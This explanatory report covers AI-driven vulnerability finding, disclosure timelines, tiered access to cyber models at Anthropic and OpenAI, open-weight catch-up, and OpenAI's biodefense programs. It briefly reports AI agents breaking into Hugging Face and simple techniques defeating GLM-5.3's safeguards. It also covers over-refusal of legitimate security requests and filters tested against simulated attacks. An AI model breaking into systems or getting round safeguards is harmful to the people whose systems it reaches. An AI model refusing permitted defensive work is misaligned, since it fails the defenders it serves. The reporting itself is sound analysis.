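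On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it still had not published some high-severity and critical flaws more than 90 days after reporting them. It gave their maintainers another 30 days. The company didn't say how many of these flaws still lacked a patch, so the statement doesn't show how far behind the repairs were.

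Anthropic presumably misses some unannounced patches, which it has to find itself by using Claude to search projects' code. But even if maintainers had fixed twice as many flaws as Anthropic knew about, the total would be 1,258, only a quarter of the flaws it had reported.

The evidence for overloaded maintainers is stronger. Several told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November. Some of the November reports were only days old, which would account for part of the drop. Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it left out those that had waited longest without a patch.

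Anthropic's own review process adds another delay before maintainers hear of a flaw. In May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed high or critical flaws. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 findings to be real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through this process. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others may have needed no report. Still, Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they don't have the capacity to report.

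According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. By October 8, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It said that its capacity for human review was still the bottleneck.

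### Sending the reports without checking them

Anthropic can shorten its queue by letting maintainers check reports themselves, and it had already begun doing this for those who asked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), these maintainers had received nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October. The November dashboard listed only 3,225, so Anthropic had apparently removed well over a thousand reports that maintainers had already received. Anthropic explained that many of the removed reports duplicated its other findings and that it had withdrawn some others.

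OSS Scanner makes this fast track a regular service. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial in which professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure. Another 11 were real but repeated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid.

Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library. Arapov said that AI reports from about 18 months earlier had been "appalling," but that Anthropic's reports, including those nobody had checked, were as good as people's and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer could confirm the flaw immediately.

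The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, signed up for OSS Scanner in late October and received 45 vulnerability reports at once on November 5. VulnCheck soon reported that, of the first 34, the maintainers had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet ruled on nine.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, later gave the results for all 45 reports. He and his colleagues confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 of the other reports as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The patch proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw that the report warned about.

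Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth correcting, but only five identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl's confirmation rate for these reports, 11 percent, was below its average for 2026. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the rate somewhat.

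Three differences help reconcile the trial's results with curl's. The professional testers checked findings that Claude had rated high or critical, while Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low and the other medium. Curl's code has also been examined closely for decades, so it may have fewer serious flaws left. Finally, an outside tester can confirm that a bug exists, but the maintainers decide whether it matters for the way people use the program.

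Even the correct reports took a lot of work. Stenberg complained that they were far too long. Some of the proposed patches were nearly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the problem and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he published his account. He thought the problems were so minor that curl might reconsider taking part if later scans found more like them.

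Curl's maintainers were already busy before the project joined. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October 14 release would fix 22 security flaws. The project had moved the release forward by a few weeks because one of the flaws was significant. A team with that workload has good reason to resent a long report about a bug that no user has encountered, even if the report is accurate.

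On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic recommends scans for projects that already keep up with their verified reports of serious flaws, and says that many other projects are overwhelmed. This is sensible advice, but it means that the service is least suited to the projects with the least spare time.

### Patch the Planet and companies' own code

OpenAI's Patch the Planet does more of the work for maintainers. Security experts, including those at Trail of Bits, use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check what the models find, and write and test patches before asking maintainers to review them. By late 2026, OpenAI had reported 1,885 issues in 65 projects. The program had produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458.

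Maintainers accepted 69 percent of Patch the Planet's patches. The number of accepted patches was about 24 percent of the number of issues, twice the 12 percent of reported flaws that had patches in Anthropic's program. Patch the Planet averaged seven accepted patches per project, while Anthropic's program averaged fewer than one across 680 projects.

These comparisons favor OpenAI's approach, but they are rough. OpenAI counts issues that still need checking, and one patch might fix several. Its experts could also choose projects whose maintainers were ready to help, and 65 projects are much easier to support than 680. Anthropic includes patches with its reports where it can, so the main difference may be how much expert time each project receives rather than who drafts the patches.

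The cost of that time is hard to work out. OpenAI says it has committed $17 million to open-source security, but this includes credits and support for partners besides Trail of Bits. Anthropic gives most of its open-source support in credits, which can't pay for a volunteer's time.

Companies can repair flaws much faster in code they own. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Security's customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by late November, according to EconoTimes.

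The explanation is convincing, since a company can order its programmers to apply a patch and doesn't have to keep the flaw secret from its staff. But Anthropic didn't say how many flaws Claude Security had found for these customers or how serious the 2,100 repaired ones were. The repaired flaws could have been a small share of the total, and companies may have started with the easiest repairs.

### Shorter deadlines and slow installation

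From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a high or critical flaw before it publishes the flaw, and 45 days for anything less serious. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45.

The company argues that flaws no longer stay secret for long, because a flaw that one model can find, another probably can too. There is some evidence for this. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Evidently, either someone else had noticed these flaws or a programmer had removed them by chance while changing the code. If attackers are finding the same flaws, keeping them secret for a long time mainly helps the attackers.

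But if a project can't write a patch within the shorter deadline of 30 days, attackers could learn about the flaw from Anthropic's report while users have no way to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, avoids rigid deadlines. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner are exempt too. How well the policy works will depend on how readily Anthropic grants extensions to small projects that are willing to fix a flaw but can't do it in time.

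A patch also has to reach users. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the open-source project releases a fix, and warns that many users may not have installed it. OpenAI counts a patch as accepted when maintainers agree to include it, which can happen before the fix is released.

None of the counts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google shows how many users have installed a fix. Anthropic advises organizations to test and install updates faster, and to use protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as a second login step and detailed activity logs.

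## Who could use the strongest cyber models, and did defenders get them first?

The largest technology companies got the strongest AI models for cybersecurity months before attackers could download anything similar, but many smaller defenders did not. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations a head start of nearly five months, but it opened its Mythos models to independent researchers and volunteer maintainers only after a comparable model was free to download. OpenAI gave a wider range of defenders access earlier, though it kept its least restricted models for a smaller group.

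OpenAI wrote in 2023 that advanced AI should benefit defenders "first and most," but it didn't say whether "first" meant before the general public gets a new model or before attackers have anything as good. A developer can choose when to sell its own model to the public, but not when a rival will give away one that is just as strong.

### Project Glasswing, from 50 members to open applications

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to outside organizations on April 7, 2026, the same day Nolan (2026) published *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. It named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic supported the program with the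 $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations described earlier.

These partners write or run software that billions of people use, so one fix by Apple or the Linux Foundation can protect people outside Glasswing. But most of the partners already had large security teams. A regional hospital could benefit only indirectly, by installing its suppliers' fixes.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The program then had about 200 members, but Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually.

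In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release, but it announced one a week later. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos models that passes risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the filter was deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate security work. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it seems to have given up some precision to release Fable 5. The public got a Mythos-class model on June 9, but without most of what made it valuable to security researchers. Glasswing members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have those limits.

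In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders results from Mythos 5 without access to the model. It offered the Claude Security scans described earlier and let security vendors start building Mythos 5 into their products. Someone who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches can't steer the model toward an attack.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three levels of access. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, by showing a government ID and describing their work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Applicants for Red Team Access, which covers authorized attacks on an organization's systems, need evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports. Anthropic aims to answer them within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. The US government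 helps review applications for the highest level, Specialized Access, which is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access.

Todd also reports results from Anthropic's test of the levels against simulated multi-stage attacks. The public model's filters stopped every attempt at the first request, and those on Defense Access stopped 46 of 50. Red Team Access stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as with no safeguards. So Defense Access, the level open to individuals, still blocks nearly all offensive work, which may be appropriate, since it is meant for investigating attacks and confirming flaws.

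### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Glasswing. People who prove their identity through the program face fewer blocks when they do security work. OpenAI promised to put its most capable models "in the hands of defenders first" and warned that other developers, including those who publish their models' weights, would soon have similar models.

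OpenAI expanded the program on April 14, a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). That month it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of its main model. OpenAI said the model had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 flaws, according to the news site Claw Times, which cites MacRumors. "Contributed" could mean anything from finding a flaw to making small edits to a patch.

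OpenAI released the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure as a limited preview on May 7. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how the company's models responded to the same request at three levels of access. In the request, a defender asks for a demonstration of an already published flaw to check that a patch for it works.

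- With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refuses to write the exploit. It offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a company is running an affected version.
- With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a small vulnerable server to try it on, so the whole test can take place on the defender's own computer. If the defender then asks to run the test against a live website, it refuses.
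- GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the test of the live website too, after trying it on the practice server.

A request to test a live website looks the same whether the website belongs to the person asking or to a stranger. OpenAI therefore has to rely on what it knows about the customer, and it requires stronger proof of identity and closer monitoring as it loosens restrictions.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks before the May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Defenders therefore had fewer restrictions than other customers, but they don't seem to have had the underlying model before anyone else. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on June 22, was also more capable. According to OpenAI, it scored 39.5 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26 percent for GPT-5.5.

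OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and announced its present access levels on August 10 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the main models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that AI models refused legitimate requests. OpenAI measured this with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Its main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary customers and 2 percent for customers with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent.

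This result shows that nearly all the extra freedom to develop attacks comes with Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue looks almost useless by this measure, but OpenAI tested it on the kinds of requests that the main model's own training leads it to refuse. The result doesn't show how often the model refuses Blue customers when they review code or investigate a break-in.

The models in Daybreak Red aren't always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. A maintainer who mainly needs clear reports might be better off with Daybreak Blue.

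OpenAI came closest to keeping its promise to give defenders early access with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having "critical" cyber abilities, but their lead was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organizations got Astra on September 3, and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days." OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, but it used that time to strengthen safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for certain partners and gave other Daybreak customers a version that handled common defensive tasks. For most approved defenders, the lasting advantage is again that the model refuses their requests less often.

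### The $1 billion for utilities, banks and local governments

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders who have little money or staff. It gave priority to water and electricity providers, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The money covers subsidized use of Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships, starting in the United States. OpenAI wants recipients to use all of it within six months, by early March 2027.

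The sum is ten times what Anthropic committed to Glasswing in credits, but neither figure is cash. OpenAI also hasn't said how large the subsidy is for each customer, and even a half-price scan could still be too expensive for a small town.

As of November 1, OpenAI was still advertising the offer but gave no figure for how much of it defenders had used. In September it had reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, but that number includes everyone in Daybreak, such as security companies and law enforcement, and does not measure usage.

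OpenAI says NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month with OpenAI's cyber models, one of the few published usage figures. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's input price for Mythos Preview, that would cost $7.5 million a month. Using up $1 billion in six months would take about $167 million a month, equal to the spending of about 22 customers of NATO's size. OpenAI's prices may differ, and some of the money will go to training, but the comparison suggests how hard it would be for small water utilities to use this much AI by March. A short deadline makes sense if attacks are about to get worse, but it favors organizations that already have software to scan and people to read the results.

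Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* raises the related objection that many utilities need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this through a trial with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives thousands of American public bodies warnings and help during attacks. The trial gives an initial group of public agencies and water systems access to Daybreak, training and hands-on help.

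A week later, OpenAI agreed to approve every verified government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue, at half the usual usage price. The agreement runs through 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Governments can also ask for Daybreak Red, but at full price. OpenAI didn't say whether the discounts count toward the $1 billion. It has also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure.

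### Google's narrower program

Google doesn't appear to run a public program like Daybreak or Anthropic's program, in which security professionals can apply for a less restricted model. Its nearest equivalent is the restricted version of CodeMender, which runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google is also a member of Glasswing, which gives it access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it sells access to that model through its cloud platform.

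Google promised less than OpenAI did about early access for defenders. In 2024 it argued for sharing security data so that defenders would have better models than attackers, but it didn't say that defenders would get Google's own models before the public. The table shows the levels of access the three companies offered in fall 2026.

| Company | Level | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
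| Anthropic | Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Approved organizations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking patches |
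| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Approved organizations and individuals | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits, authorized attacks |
| Google | CodeMender with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | A few governments and trusted partners | Finding and repairing flaws |

### A few selected partners or many verified ones

Anthropic had good reasons to start small. It could examine the security of 50 organizations far more closely than that of several thousand, and each additional user is another account that a criminal might steal. The first members could also do the most good per user, because they maintain code that everyone else depends on. The Linux Foundation, for example, would probably prevent more harm with Mythos Preview than one town's water department would.

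But the water department has problems that the Linux Foundation will never look at. It may run custom software or have mistakenly connected a control system to the internet. OpenAI argued in June that defensive AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" because defenders everywhere have their own systems to check. That argument is strongest for local weaknesses like these, which no supplier can patch remotely.

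Selective access may also be unfair to smaller security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got Mythos Preview at launch, while smaller competitors had to wait. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security companies have the best tools. Broader access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since OpenAI still decides who gets Daybreak Red. Both developers also earn money from the customers they approve.

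The main objection to broad access is that checking someone's identity reveals little about what that person will do. An employee of a respectable testing firm could misuse the model, or a thief could take over the employee's account. One sample request in OpenAI's August announcement asks for a tool that gets around a computer's protection for stored browser data. GPT-5.6-Cyber helps with this, and the result would be as useful to a criminal as to a tester. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys (small devices needed to log in) to make stolen passwords less useful.

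The models can also cause harm without a malicious user. In August, OpenAI was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had not been involved, but acknowledged that any model with reduced safeguards brings extra risk from misuse or its own behavior. It recommends running such models in isolated environments and separately checking risky actions. A large security company can probably manage that more easily than a small utility.

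In practice, the two companies never differed as much as their arguments suggested. OpenAI restricted its own cyber model after criticizing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to an April 30 TechCrunch headline listed by AppSec Santa. By October, Anthropic was accepting applications from individuals. Both companies now offer a widely available level of access that blocks most offensive work and a level open to fewer users that permits much more.

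Both also let security vendors build the models into products, so a hospital, for example, can benefit without applying for access. This reduces the risk of misuse and suits organizations without experts, but customers can't ask the model about problems the product wasn't designed for.

Whichever approach developers take, customers depend on them for continued access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Governments can also intervene. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, approved customers could use later Mythos models, but a hospital that relied on a suspended model for its defenses would have needed a replacement immediately.

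Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid this dependence. The Decoder notes that defenders can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and rely on a version that no supplier can change or shut off. Attackers get the same benefits, and a developer can't take back a model it has published.

### How long the head start lasted

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Z.ai held back the weights at first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report. It published the weights on August 28, 143 days after Anthropic launched Glasswing.

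| Date in 2026 | Days since Glasswing began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to its first partners |
| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic announces about 150 more members |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic announces Fable 5 for the public, with risky cyber work blocked |
| August 21 | 136 | Anthropic's business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 |
| August 28 | 143 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
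| September 3 | 149 | OpenAI releases Astra and announces the $1 billion subsidy |
| October 6 | 182 | Individuals can apply to use Mythos models directly |

The first Glasswing partners had nearly five months of access before GLM-5.3 was available to everyone. The organizations added in June had less than three months, and they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. Business customers had Mythos 5 for one week before GLM-5.3 came out. Independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until 39 days after GLM-5.3 became free to download, though by then Anthropic was offering a newer version.

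OpenAI's broader approach served these smaller defenders better. By May 7, verified users could get GPT-5.5 with looser filters, 113 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker than Mythos Preview, but it was more useful to defenders who couldn't get into Glasswing.

These figures assume that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic largely treats it that way. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" and reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making unrestricted rivals look dangerous, but it also had little reason to admit that its partners' head start was over.

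In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, on an index of cyber abilities from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Six to seven months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights was late January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. On this measure, GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat behind Mythos Preview in August, in which case the first partners' real lead was longer than 143 days.

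The gap also depends on the task. Z.ai reported, according to KIberblick, that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 at finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It was behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them, so an open-weight model like this one may help defenders more for a while.

Two other estimates suggest that the lead is shrinking or could shrink. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3, but he measured general ability rather than cybersecurity. A delay of several months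 is still valuable to anyone who can use it to repair software, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless.

### Whether small defenders had enough time

Large software companies can do a lot in six months, but volunteer maintainers are much slower. According to Todd, Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical in severity. The totals come from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had patched. By November, open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

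A small hospital or water utility mostly runs software that other people write. Its own access to a strong model matters less than whether its suppliers had that access, used it to fix their products and got the fixes installed. Glasswing may therefore have helped many small organizations that never joined. But a new fix can put those who are slow to install it at greater risk. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee 2026), from Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An organization that takes three months to install updates gives attackers much more time than they need.

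The early evidence of harm is mixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April, since little seemed to have changed a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A rush of critical flaws in popular software and more reports of hacking then followed, in what some people called "Black October." At the end of that month, he still largely held his view but had become nervous about it. It isn't clear how much of the rush came from GLM-5.3, and some of it may be a good sign, since defenders also publish flaws when they find and fix them.

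Small defenders can run GLM-5.3 too, but not on an ordinary office computer, because it needs at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick. They could rent a larger computer, but they would still need someone who knows what to do with the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs are probably easier to use, but they have their own requirements. For example, Defense Access currently requires organizations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which is more of a nuisance for a utility with one IT worker than for a company with a security team.

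If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, one with the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra would appear in March or early April 2027. OpenAI's plan to have its $1 billion subsidy used up by early March fits that estimate well. If the gap is closer to AISI's lower figure of four months, such a model could arrive in January, when many of the utilities and towns the subsidy is meant for may still be learning to use it.

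## What became of the biosecurity plans?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had kept the three main biodefense promises it made in June 2025. But there seems to be no public record of a tool from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind detecting an outbreak, stopping a dangerous DNA order or producing a medical countermeasure.

In its statement of June 18, 2025, OpenAI promised to host a biodefense summit that July, develop a way to give vetted institutions its most helpful biology models, and help new biosecurity companies get started. It also urged governments and companies to strengthen society's defenses outside AI through better synthesis screening, earlier detection of new pathogens, and infrastructure more resistant to biological threats. OpenAI can fairly be held to its own three promises. Screening, detection and infrastructure depend mainly on lawmakers, health agencies and DNA suppliers,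 so slow progress there is weaker evidence against OpenAI.

OpenAI had biosecurity safeguards well before it had defensive tools. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology, meaning it might give real help to a novice trying to create a biological threat. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes a traffic-light system for biological questions. The system blocks red requests, which seek help with weapons and have no legitimate purpose. Yellow requests might also have a scientific use, and the system usually answers them only in general terms. Green requests cover basic science and usually get a normal answer. OpenAI had concluded that building a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, so it also looked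 for long-running patterns of misuse. It released its first specialized model for biologists nine months after ChatGPT agent.

### The summit and two startups

The summit took place as planned. Government researchers and nonprofit groups attended, according to Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They discussed how OpenAI's models could help biodefense and, to some extent, how to reduce dual-use risks. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any decisions from the meeting. It may have met some of its later partners there, but there is no public evidence of this.

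OpenAI helped startups mainly by buying stakes in them. In October 2025 it joined the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Lux Capital in investing $30 million in Valthos, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). A month later it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Red Queen Bio to Counter AI-Enabled Bioweapon Threats* (2025). Both sums include other investors' money, so OpenAI's own share was less than the combined $45 million.

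Valthos had nine employees when it announced the investment. GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025) describes Valthos's planned product as an early warning system that combines biological data from air, wastewater and other sources. Wastewater is useful because it carries genetic material from people who haven't seen a doctor, so a new pathogen may show up there before hospitals notice it. The hard part is distinguishing the pathogen from the many harmless microbes in the same sample.

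Valthos doesn't appear to have announced a finished product or a detection since then. It did try to interest the US government in such tools through a lobbying firm, which pushed for language about AI and biological threats in the annual defense bill. Legis1, which covers lobbying disclosures, reports that Valthos paid the firm $40,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and ended the contract on June 15. The end of the contract doesn't show whether the software works.

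Red Queen Bio grew out of HelixNano, another biotechnology company. According to TechInformed, it plans to map the biological threats that AI could make possible and to build countermeasures before anyone uses them. It plans to use leading AI models, automated laboratories and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If the plan works, doctors could have a treatment ready on the first day of an attack. But the company has to guess which threats to prepare for, and a detailed map of them could also help an attacker. At launch, the company described a research program, which has produced no known countermeasure yet.

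### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI kept its promise of access for vetted institutions about ten months after making it, when it introduced GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, for work in chemistry, genomics and protein engineering. Drug discovery was the main commercial use, and the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

To get access, an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own rules against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. These requirements partly answer a question Teran raised in 2025 about how OpenAI would vet researchers, but they don't show how strictly OpenAI applies them or how many applicants it rejects.

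The vetting is meant to limit who gets detailed help with failed laboratory experiments. Advice on why cells keep dying could help a vaccine laboratory, but it could also help someone growing a dangerous virus. In June 2025, OpenAI said that such detailed help could be risky in the wrong hands and that it would withhold it from the general public. A year later, an update to GPT-Rosalind improved the model's ability to give this help, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026).

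OpenAI widened access in several steps:

- In April 2026, business customers in the United States could apply.
- In June, OpenAI accepted eligible organizations worldwide, though the model was still a research preview.
- On September 11, OpenAI ended the preview and confirmed worldwide access for eligible organizations. It said that published prices would apply from October 5.
- On October 15, it offered sponsored access to eligible university laboratories, as it announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

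The September announcement changed the product's status and price more than its geographic reach. GPT-Rosalind remained open only to approved users. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription does not give access. Anyone can use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, but it is a general research aid.

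OpenAI's tests of GPT-Rosalind measured research skills. On LABBench2, a set of laboratory-related tasks such as finding papers and designing protocols, the model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies with AI, tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th percentile at generating new sequences.

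Choosing the best of ten answers probably overstates the model's ability, because a laboratory wouldn't know in advance which answer to trust. But even the second result would be impressive for a single scientist. Neither test shows that a health agency could find an outbreak sooner or that a vaccine would reach patients faster.

OpenAI published a safety report for a newer version, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on October 30. It reports tests of useful abilities, such as medicinal chemistry, and of biological and chemical dangers. The tests still measure what the model can do, not what happened when defenders used it.

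### Rosalind Biodefense and its partners

At the end of May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind part of a dedicated biodefense program. It offered sponsored access and technical support to outside developers who build defensive tools, and opened the model to selected public health and biodefense agencies in the United States and allied countries. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company had briefed the White House and several federal agencies beforehand.

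Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or midsized companies can apply from anywhere in the world. On the application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks applicants to explain what success would look like and how they will share their results, and it gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. Recipients get free use of the model through OpenAI's API, which is little help to a team that mainly lacks laboratory space. OpenAI has not published the total amount of free use or the number of recipients.

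OpenAI named four early partners, and they planned very different work.

Fourth Eon Biosecurity wanted to test GPT-Rosalind in its function-based DNA screening system, which produces a detailed threat assessment of a sequence. The system must not stop too many harmless orders, because most customers are ordinary laboratories and each false alarm takes a reviewer's time. At launch, the company's chief scientist said only that the company was excited to test the model.

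Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, already uses AI, supercomputers, simulations and physical experiments to design medical countermeasures. It was examining whether OpenAI's models could help its scientists interpret data and choose stronger drug candidates. Better choices could save months of laboratory work on molecules that would fail. But if Livermore finds a good drug, it will be hard to tell how much OpenAI's model contributed, because the laboratory already had other powerful tools.

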